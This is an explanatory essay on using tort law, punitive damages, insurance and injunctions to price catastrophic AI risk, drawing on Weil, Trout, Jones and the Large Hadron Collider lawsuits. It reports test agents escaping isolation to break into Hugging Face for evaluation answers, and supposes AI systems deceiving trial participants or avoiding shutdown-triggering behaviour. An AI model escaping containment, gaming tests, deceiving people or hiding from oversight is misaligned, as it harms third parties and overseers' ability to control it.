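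EP measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If those same precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

Suppose the system also confuses milligrams with micrograms, and this makes another 100 participants ill at a cost of $100,000 each. Checking the units would do little to stop a system that deceives people, so EP is 0.2 for the participants harmed by the unit error and 1 for the people the system deceived. The average EP is 0.6, and CT is now $20 million.

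| Group of 100 participants | EP ÷ EA | Punitive damages each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived into joining | 1.67 | $16.7 million | $1.67 billion |
| Given the wrong dose | 0.33 | $3.3 million | $0.33 billion |

The total is still $2 billion. If the company fixed the dosing errors, it would save $10 million in compensation, but the deceived participants would receive the full $2 billion. The company can reduce the total only by reducing the risk of catastrophe or preventing every compensable harm.

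### When only one system in ten causes a case

A $2 billion award is correct if every system this dangerous causes a smaller harm that reaches court. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk with an expected cost of $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant, for the expected payment to equal that cost.

Weil's formula allows for this, because he defines CT as the *expected* compensable harm. A 1 in 10 chance of $10 million in harm gives a CT of $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is then a tenth of CT, so each receives $200 million, and the total is $20 billion.

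But Weil then suggests a shortcut that removes the correction. He assumes the developer will withdraw the system after it fails, so a court can estimate CT by adding up the harm the system has done. That gives $10 million, which brings the award back down to $2 billion. The drug trial example has the same problem, since its figure of $20 million per participant doesn't account for dangerous systems that never cause a case. To price the risk correctly, a court would have to follow the definition, which means estimating the chance of the small harm as well as the large one.

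The rarer these cases are, the larger the award has to be:

| Share of such systems that cause a case | Award needed | Award per participant |
|---|---|---|
| All | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 trillion | $20 billion |

The developer with $400 billion at stake could not pay the last of these awards. If fewer than 1 in 200 such systems lead to a near-miss case, even the near-miss award is too large to collect, and the developer again expects to pay less than the expected cost of the risk.

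### Estimating the probability

There have been too few AI catastrophes to tell whether a system's chance of causing one is 0.2% or 0.02%. Weil suggests that specialist evaluators could estimate this chance in parts. For each route to a catastrophe, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could.

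Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system could disable a country's power grid, and a 0.5% chance that it would do so if it could. The chance of the catastrophe is then 0.1%. If a second route has a 5% chance of being possible and a 2% chance of happening if it is, it adds another 0.1%. If either route would cause $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm from both is $2 billion. Weil treats such a total as a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed other routes. Evaluators could also look for general warning signs, such as deception or resistance to being shut down.

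The jury has to use the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or deployed the system. Jurors who know that the system failed in the drug trial may overestimate the danger. They could also underestimate it, because by the time the case is heard the company has probably withdrawn the system and the risk is close to zero. Weil would count what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, so a developer could not avoid the charge by refusing to test.

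A very small probability can account for most of the damages. In an example Weil gave Filan, the chance that a system kills a million people is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that it wipes out humanity is one in a million. At $14.2 million a death, the first risk costs $1.42 billion and the second about $114 billion, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. If the jury thought extinction was ten times less likely, the award would fall by more than $100 billion, and no later evidence would show which figure was right.

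Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator has to decide whether a rule is worth its cost, and usually does so before the system has failed, earlier than a jury would. Juries could also hear experts from both sides. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants strict regulation but thinks the risk can't be estimated.

However, a regulator can often use a rougher estimate of the risk than a court can. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The safeguard is worth requiring whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%, but punitive damages would be $200 million at the lower risk and $20 billion at the higher one. Weil expects juries' errors to balance out, and they might if high and low estimates were equally common. But a company cannot pay more than it has, which limits the highest awards but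 not the lowest, so large random errors would make the average payment too low.

### Recklessness and the limit on ratios

Under current American law, most near-miss cases would not qualify for punitive damages because claimants would have to prove malice or recklessness, which Weil accepts is unlikely to be possible in most cases of AI harm. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), the full article behind the proposal, would drop this requirement. It would also treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that developers would be strictly liable. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this to the law on blasting with dynamite, where someone hit by the rubble can claim even if the blaster was careful.

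State courts could make these changes, but Weil thinks legislation would work better because developers would know the rules in advance. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused. Such liability would help people who suffer harm, but charging for a catastrophe that did not happen would need a further rule.

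But a legislature cannot remove the constitutional limits. In the drug trial, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and they would be 2,000 times if only one system in ten caused a case. The Supreme Court usually accepts ratios up to about 9 to 1, at which the participants could receive $90 million in total, or 4.5% of the $2 billion.

The Court has sometimes counted harm that did not occur. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), an oil and gas company had tried to cheat another out of its royalties. The jury awarded $19,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. The Court upheld the award, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions of dollars if it had succeeded.

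That precedent helps Weil less than it first appears to. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said the potential harm has to be harm to the claimant, and nearly all of the $1 trillion in harm would have fallen on other people. A participant in the drug trial could still argue that the catastrophe might have killed her, and $20 million is only about 1.4 times the value of a statistical life. But the Court has usually asked what harm was likely to result, and a 0.2% chance is hard to describe as likely.

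Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the change would affect all of tort law, not only AI cases. If courts can charge developers for catastrophes that did not happen, a chemical company with a small leak could face the same claim. A legislature could avoid both problems by passing an AI-only law that makes the charge a penalty owed to the state, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

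The state would also be a more sensible recipient than the victim. In Weil's example, someone with a $100,000 injury receives $20 million, which could tempt people to seek out small injuries from dangerous systems. His article proposes paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

### Preventing or hiding the small harm

If companies have to pay heavily for near misses, they will try to have fewer of them, possibly without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a $50 million filter would stop an AI system from deceiving trial participants but leave the 0.2% risk of catastrophe unchanged. If the filter prevented the only compensable harm the system was going to cause, the company would avoid $2 billion in punitive damages, but the public would be no safer from a catastrophe. The public might even be less safe, because the deception would no longer reveal the problem.

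The elasticities in the formula deal with part of this by giving little weight to injuries that a company can prevent without reducing the larger risk. The punitive damages still add up to $2 billion as long as some other claim remains, but if none does, the formula yields no damages. Weil accepts that the cheapest way to reduce small harms may not reduce uninsurable risks by a similar amount, though he sees no strong reason to expect such a mismatch.

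A company could also hide an incident after it happens. The participants in the drug trial know they are ill, but they may not know that an AI system deceived them, and the company holds the records. A developer that voluntarily published a report on the deception could give claimants the evidence for a $2 billion award.

Adjusting the award for the chance of getting caught would remove most of this advantage. A company that reports every incident would pay $2 billion for each, while a company that hides nine out of ten would pay $20 billion for the one that came to light. Both would pay an average of $2 billion per incident, so hiding incidents would save nothing. But the court would have to know how many incidents the company had hidden, and the company would have a strong incentive not to disclose them.

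### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the proposal does not work if an uninsurable risk is unlikely to produce a smaller harm first. A developer that expects no near misses does not expect to pay punitive damages, and it cannot pay the damages for a catastrophe.

This risk may be greatest with the most dangerous systems. An AI system that clumsily deceives people to finish one clinical trial is likely to end up in court. A more capable system with longer-term aims might avoid any behaviour that would lead its developer to shut it down. The first system's developer would then pay too much in damages, and the second's would pay almost nothing.

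Weil would also make developers carry insurance, with the required cover increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was still advocating the combination in February 2026, according to an announcement for one of his talks (Harvard, 2026). An insurer would charge the developer before anything went wrong, but only for losses the insurer expected to pay. If the developer never causes a near miss and the catastrophe would cost more than the policy covers, the premium would be too low. Some states, including California, forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a law requiring this cover would have to change that rule.

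### Trout's alternative

Trout doubts that near-miss damages would make developers much safer, even when such cases arise. He expects courts to struggle to identify which small harms are linked to uninsurable risks, and to produce estimates that vary widely from case to case. A developer would learn years later that it owed, say, $2 billion, with no clear idea which precaution would have reduced the amount. It might decide that spending on good lawyers would reduce its liability more reliably than spending on safety research.

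He would instead have the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, in return for covering disasters that private insurers cannot. If the expected cost of those disasters was $2 billion, the fee would be $2 billion. The developer would pay whether or not a near miss happened, so the fee would also cover catastrophes that give no warning.

A survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If most respondents answer honestly, each can expect to earn the most by being honest too. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

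This would be more predictable than a jury, and developers could learn from the survey questions which dangers affect their fees. But experts who are paid for honest answers can still be wrong. The method rewards them for agreeing with each other, because nobody can wait to see whether the catastrophe happens, and they may all share the same mistake. They would also answer before the system had failed, without the evidence that Weil thinks would help a jury.

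### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks.

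In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) called the known loss of data "fairly benign", since the agents had taken answers to a test, but he thought they could easily have reached more sensitive targets. He would hold developers strictly liable, which would make it easier for Hugging Face to recover its costs. But those costs might be small, and strict liability alone would add nothing to the damages for the more serious attack that could have happened.

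Two lawsuits followed. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a public interest law group filed one on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the group's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again and that OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

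California's Attorney General sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without the safeguards it puts on its public products, in an environment they could escape. The complaint says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also describes attacks on other organisations and on OpenAI's own systems, and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

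OpenAI told Boone that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. The company said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Besides civil penalties and the surrender of profits, the state wants the court to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and order the company to change them. It also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

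None of these remedies depends on how bad the attack could have been. Hugging Face's logs recorded about 17,600 actions by the attackers. If a court counted each one as a violation and charged the maximum of $2,500, the penalties would come to $44 million, or $88 million if both OpenAI organisations named in the suit had to pay. An action that nearly disabled a hospital would carry the same $2,500 penalty as one that copied a test answer. To reach the $2 billion in Weil's example, the court would have to find 800,000 violations.

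A judge who ordered OpenAI to improve safety would only have to decide that the testing was dangerous enough to stop or change. No one would have to put a price on the risk. But once OpenAI had complied, the order would give it no financial reason to reduce the remaining risk.

### What a court would have to find

A court would need a different case from California's to charge OpenAI for a worse attack that did not happen. Hugging Face, or another organisation the agents harmed, would have to sue for its own losses and qualify for punitive damages, which in California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so the state's allegations, if true, might meet that test more easily than a typical AI accident would.

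The court would then need several findings that no American court has made about an AI system:

- what catastrophe the agents could have caused, and how much it would have cost;
- how likely a reasonable developer would have thought it was when OpenAI started the tests;
- how far the precautions that would have prevented the break-in would also have prevented the catastrophe.

The last of these is probably the easiest. Better isolation and monitoring would have helped stop both the break-in and a more destructive attack by the same agents. They would have done much less to stop criminals from misusing a model after its release, so the court should give that danger little weight.

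The other incidents would complicate the calculation. Suppose OpenAI's testing carried an expected $2 billion of uninsurable harm, and the incidents in which it lost control of its agents caused a total of $20 million of compensable harm, including $5 million to Hugging Face. Weil's formula would give Hugging Face a quarter of the punitive damages, or $500 million, if every injury had the same elasticity. If nobody else sued, OpenAI would never pay the other $1.5 billion. To make OpenAI pay the full amount, the court would have to count only the compensable harm that it expected to lead to successful claims.

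The probability would be much harder to establish. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control, but a jury would need a numerical probability to multiply by $1 trillion. To estimate one, it would need the details of the incidents, including what the agents tried to do and what stopped them. California says that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all of the incidents and answered its subpoenas mostly with material already public. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

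## Pricing harms that leave no one to claim

Hugging Face could still sue after the break-in, but a large enough disaster would also kill the people who could have claimed damages.

Suppose an AI system that runs the heating in a block of flats lets carbon monoxide into one flat at night. If only the 40-year-old father is home and dies, his wife and children can claim the $1.74 million from the earlier example. If all four members of the family die, nobody who lived on his wages is left to claim. In England, the people entitled to the fixed bereavement payment are dead too, so the claim may be little more than the cost of four funerals, or about $60,000. Some American states would let the grandparents claim for lost companionship, but the company could still pay less for four deaths than for one.

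The same thing would happen on a larger scale. Suppose everyone in the world has four close relatives who could claim for their death, and a disaster kills people at random:

| Share of people killed | Deaths | Deaths with a surviving relative |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 800 million |
| 50% | 4 billion | 3.75 billion |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 99% | 7.9 billion | 310 million |
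| 100% | 8 billion | 0 |

Once about two-thirds of people have died, each further death removes more claims than it adds. In practice, the number of claims would start to fall sooner because families tend to live and die together. Survivors would also need a working court and a defendant with assets left to pay them, so claims would probably stop long before the last row of the table.

Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case* that American law generally awards nothing for death itself, so the damages for a quick end of the world might be zero.

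People not yet born have no claim either. A child injured in the womb can usually sue after birth, but a child who is never born because the parents died can't. A legislature could appoint a guardian to represent future people, but if they never exist, nobody can receive the damages.

A permanent harm can still leave someone able to sue. CCC's brain injury will never heal, and she recovered millions of pounds for it. If an AI system released a plant disease that wiped out a crop for good, the farmers could claim. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) treats both human extinction and survival without any chance of rebuilding a civilisation as existential risks. In the second case, there would be many injured people but perhaps no court that could make anyone pay them.

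### What people would pay beforehand

The loss can still be priced before it happens, for the same reason one death can. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a value of $10 million a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. Paying more than a year's income can be worthwhile because it protects all the years a person has left.

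Spending money on safety may not work, however, so Jones, an economist at Stanford, builds a model to find the best amount. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time humanity either dies out or survives, and the danger is over. More spending lowers the chance of extinction, but each extra dollar does less than the last. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

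s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more on reducing it. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years for an American who consumes $56,000 a year. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

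His main calculation is less pessimistic about what money can do. It assumes that half of the 1% risk is removable, and that spending a full year's economic output would remove half of that part. The best amount is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would still leave a 0.67% chance of extinction. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
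|---|---|
| Main calculation | 15.8% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A future generation as large as today's population also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random from a range. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, about twice the output the United States lost during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it.

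These are budgets for a whole country, and charging one developer for the risk would be very different. At $10 million a life, a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected harm of $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Even counting only American deaths, a developer worth $1.25 trillion could pay for the expected harm only if the probability were below about 1 in 2,700. Charging the full price for a system as dangerous as the one in Jones's main calculation would amount to a ban.

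Growiec and Prettner ask whether such a system would be worth building at all. They imagine a planner who wants the best outcome for everyone and has two options. In one, people keep control and the economy grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and growth jumps to 30%, but there is some chance that everyone dies at once. The highest risk the planner would accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion:

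| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic. At that level the planner would reject a system with Jones's 1% risk, and would still reject it after a decade of spending had cut the risk to 0.67%. But lowering risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 multiplies the acceptable risk by about 160. Economists estimate risk aversion from how people behave with their own money, and nobody knows whether those estimates describe people's attitude to the end of humanity. Growiec and Prettner call this uncharted territory. A court could find an expert to support almost any figure.

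### Can the value of one life be multiplied by everyone?

The Department of Transportation sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million. At that rate, 8 billion lives are worth about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's output. Thousands of people can share the cost of preventing one death, but if everyone faces certain death, there is nobody else to contribute. The lack of other contributors matters less when the danger is small. An American would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the same as for any other 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and could afford it.

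The value of a statistical life (VSL) puts the same price on a risk that everyone shares as on many separate risks with the same expected deaths. If each of 8 billion people has a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, about 800,000 will die and the rest will survive. A 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies together also means 800,000 expected deaths, so it gets the same price, though many people would think it much worse.

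Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity can make up for individual deaths by having children, so people may accept risks for themselves that humanity as a whole should not accept. If so, a value of life estimated from wages or car safety is too low for extinction. On the other hand, extinction would leave nobody to grieve, and some philosophers doubt that it would be bad at all.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, looks at what governments have actually paid to prevent this kind of disaster. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on defence against asteroids, including a mission that changed an asteroid's path in 2022. By her rough calculation, this cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000:

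$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million people) ≈ $0.75 million a life

The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because an average person has fewer years left by the time the risk arrives. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the work to others, since an American mission that deflects an asteroid protects everyone.

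A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will spend too little on a danger to the whole world, so a low budget is weak evidence that people place a low value on survival. In 2023, the same survey year as Chevalier's public opinion figures, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

The VSL also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. To show how much this matters, Johnson values a year of life at $129,000 and assumes that 6 billion people live on Earth until the Sun destroys it in 5 billion years. The total is $3.87 septillion (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). At that price, a one in a trillion chance of extinction would cost almost $4 trillion. Jones allows for only one future generation, which nearly doubles the best level of spending. The choice between these approaches depends on how much people alive now owe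 to people who may never exist, which wage studies cannot measure.

### A lower price for very small risks

Richard Posner, an American judge and the father of the Posner who wrote with Sunstein, took the opposite approach. Johnson describes how Richard Posner, in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), did the calculation for a particle accelerator on Long Island. Some people had feared that the machine might produce a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth.

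Posner began with a value of about $5 million a life, taken from studies of wages. He thought the amount people will pay to avoid a risk falls faster than the risk itself, so he lowered the value to $50,000 a life. That came to $300 trillion for 6 billion people, which he doubled to allow for future generations. He assumed the accelerator had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing disaster each year for ten years. After discounting, it had benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion and expected harm of $500 million, for a net loss of $100 million.

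Johnson objects that a death is just as bad whether its probability was one in three or one in a billion. If people pay too little attention to tiny risks, he argues, using a lower value for a life only repeats their mistake. He also shows that the result is sensitive to its assumptions. Posner guessed that the research would be worth $250 million a year. If it is worth $350 million a year and each life is valued at $35,000, which is no less plausible, the loss becomes a gain of $1.1 billion.

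Posner could reply that the VSL is only a rate, which can change with the size of the risk. But a lower rate for tiny risks would be a poor basis for charging developers. A thousand training runs, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone, carry a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. If the law priced these runs at $50,000 a life, their developers would together pay a hundredth of the charge for a single run that carried the whole risk and was priced at $5 million a life.

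### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

A court can also act before the harm by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Critics tried to get one against the Large Hadron Collider, which the research organisation CERN uses to collide particles at very high energies, because they feared it could create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the planet.

Swiss courts dismissed a suit against CERN because a treaty protects it from being sued there. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. A woman in Germany argued that her government, as a member of CERN, had to make CERN limit the collider's energy to a "harmless amount", according to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*. In February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2010) held her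 complaint inadmissible because she had not supported it well enough. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the judges also relied on the overwhelming scientific opinion that the experiments were safe.

The American suit went furthest. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), heard in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii, two men sued CERN and several American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They argued that the agencies should have studied its environmental effects first. Judge Helen Gillmor took the worry seriously, but held that the American contribution was too small for the environmental statute to apply.

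The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010 for a different reason, lack of standing. To have standing in an American federal court, a claimant must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably put right. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the judges said that a future injury has to be a "credible threat", and that one of the men, Walter Wagner, had alleged only "potential adverse consequences". The American government also did not control CERN.

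No court held a trial on whether the collider was safe. The dismissals did no harm, because the collider has run for years without causing a catastrophe, but the same rules would apply to a case about a real danger.

The standing rule fits this kind of danger badly. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone means 80,000 expected deaths, yet each person who sues can point only to their own 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the US Supreme Court refused to let environmental groups rely on the statistical likelihood that some of their many members would suffer harm. Mank (2010) expected the decision to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more generous about standing. That circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Mank has argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

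State courts have their own rules on standing, and a state government can sue over a public nuisance without being a victim itself. California is suing OpenAI on that basis.

### Stopping something that may be harmless

A claimant with standing would still have to persuade a judge to stop an activity that had not hurt anyone. American courts seldom do this, partly because safety rules usually deal with such dangers first. Johnson's best example of an exception is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A coal company wanted to remove the pillars of coal supporting its mine in a Kentucky mountainside, and the railway below feared a landslide. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would kill people only if it happened as a train was passing. The appeals court reversed the decision, saying a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

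Taken literally, that rule would have closed the railway too, since trains also kill people. In *Brennan v. Gellick* (1892), a New York court had refused to stop a builder from blasting rock, even though the explosions had already damaged the house next door. The court feared that treating all blasting as unlawful would end construction in the city. Judges have to decide how much danger is reasonable, without a numerical threshold from either case.

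Because a trial can take years, the claimant would probably ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the activity in the meantime. Under one version of the test, the claimant has to raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would cause far more hardship than granting it. Johnson notes that the end of the world easily satisfies the second part. The judge then has to decide whether the questions are serious, and may have to hold a hearing within ten days.

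*Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a Supreme Court case about naval sonar and whales, makes such an order harder to get because it requires claimants to show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Federal courts also normally make a private claimant put up money to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, which few people could do for a training run that costs billions.

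### Experts with something to lose

Most judges cannot check a paper on particle physics and would ordinarily rely on experts, but Johnson points out that every expert on the collider had a stake in the answer. Its defenders had careers that depended on it, and its opponents thought it might kill them. The two main papers on the black-hole danger had no author from outside CERN's circle.

He suggests that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion. Courts are good at this because they can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A judge could ask how settled the theory is, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, whether colleagues felt free to disagree, and who would gain from a finding of safety.

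This history reflects poorly on the collider's defenders. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole. By 2001, others had shown that this one might. CERN then said that any black hole would evaporate, but a leading physicist questioned that theory in 2004, and by 2008 CERN was relying on a new argument based on eight distant stars. A safety study for the Long Island accelerator had at first described a 1 in 5,000 limit on the risk of destroying the Earth as comfortable.

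Johnson also borrows a formula from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so:

chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is)

Suppose an expert argues that the risk of a disaster killing all 8 billion people is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. At $14.2 million a life, the expected harm rises from $114 million to about $11.5 billion, nearly all of it from the possibility that the expert's argument is flawed.

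This is a good reason not to accept a figure like one in a billion at face value. But the 1 in 10,000 in the example is invented, and an opponent of any complicated experiment could invent a similar number. Johnson himself warns that courts could end up halting every project that outsiders cannot understand. A judge can use his questions to decide how far to trust an assurance of safety, but not to measure the risk, since a biased expert may still be right. Johnson thought the odds of disaster very slim and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

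### Applying this to AI training

Johnson named artificial intelligence as a possible future case, and in some ways such a case would be easier to bring than those against the collider. No treaty protects an American developer from American courts. A claimant could also point to a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face, while the collider's opponents had none. AI researchers do not agree that their work is safe, whereas the German judges could cite overwhelming agreement among scientists that the collider was. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

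Johnson's questions about bias also apply, because developers test their own models and their staff often own shares in the company. A judge could order the company to produce its internal test results and the objections of employees who wanted to delay a release.

Physicists could argue that the collider was safe because stars had survived billions of years of cosmic-ray strikes. There is no comparable natural evidence for advanced AI, so the evidence about its risk is weaker in this respect.

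An injunction would also achieve less against an AI developer than against CERN, where stopping the only Large Hadron Collider would have removed the danger. The developer's competitors, including those in countries where the order has no force, could still train similar systems. Chevalier warns that some countries might even take more risks if the United States held back, because they have more to gain from rapid growth.

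Finally, stopping an AI system could lead to deaths, whereas stopping the collider would have delayed discoveries in physics. Suppose delaying a new model by a year would hold up medical advances that would have saved 100,000 people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone being killed by more than 1 in 80,000. Even a judge who refused to gamble with human life would be risking lives either way, and would need to know whether the reduction was that large. The judge might avoid most of the deaths from delay by letting training continue under closer isolation and outside inspection, but would still have to decide when the system was safe enough to release.

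## Checking whether liability changes what firms do

Damages reduce harm only if the people who expect to pay them take more care. Economists usually test this by comparing injuries in a state that changed its law with injuries in states that did not. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, examined the main reviews of such studies and found the evidence inconclusive in every field except the liability of company directors to shareholders.

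Car accidents are a typical case. Under no-fault insurance, injured people collect from an insurer instead of suing the driver, so careless drivers pay for less of the harm they cause. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, some researchers found that road deaths rose markedly after New Zealand and Quebec adopted pure no-fault systems, while others who studied American states found no effect.

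### Caps and medical errors

Medicine is the most studied field, because many American states have capped damages and hospitals keep records of what happens to patients. Most of the studies look at caps on noneconomic damages, meaning money for pain, grief and similar losses.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states adopted such caps. They compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which introduced caps between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that did not. In an earlier version of the paper, which Jotwell reviewed, the increase was 10% to 15% across a broad range of injuries. Deaths did not rise. Injuries rose gradually, which may explain why researchers who looked only at the first years after a cap had missed the increase.

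The study's main weaknesses are that it counts injuries from billing records, which miss many of them, and that something else may have changed in the same five states. It is also surprising that doctors would respond at all. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six good claims brings no payment, so doctors and hospitals pay for fewer than 2% of these injuries. Insurers then cover most of the cost, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on their own record. Hospitals may have more reason to respond, because many carry part of the risk themselves.

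By contrast, Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital discharge records and found no decline in quality after caps on damages. They did find signs that care improved when the law began to require a higher standard from doctors. If that is right, the standard of care that courts set may affect doctors more than the size of the award.

Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally do not make patients worse off. A hospital association helped fund the review, and hospitals benefit from caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study with no clear result may be too imprecise to detect an effect. For example, a 10% rise in injuries is easy to miss in a small sample but would still harm many people.

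*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) used records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages led to more caesarean sections and more complications of labour. Van Rooij and Brownlee report a 6% change in preventable complications but mistakenly call it a fall. Doctors usually earn more from a caesarean than from a natural birth, so they may perform more caesareans when they worry less about being sued.

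A different reform had the opposite effect. Under the "deep pockets" rule, a patient injured by both a doctor and a hospital can collect the whole award from either, and usually pursues the hospital. Some states changed the rule so that each defendant pays only its own share, which makes it harder for the doctor to leave the hospital to pay for both. Complications and caesareans fell, which suggests that damages work better when the person who can prevent the injury pays them.

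The result for caps is less secure. Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008) quotes the published paper as finding more complications only "in some specifications", so the result depends on how the researchers set up the calculation. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between bad birth outcomes and either insurance premiums or limits on liability. They suspect that obstetricians already take more precautions than are worthwhile. If so, a somewhat smaller threat of damages would do no harm.

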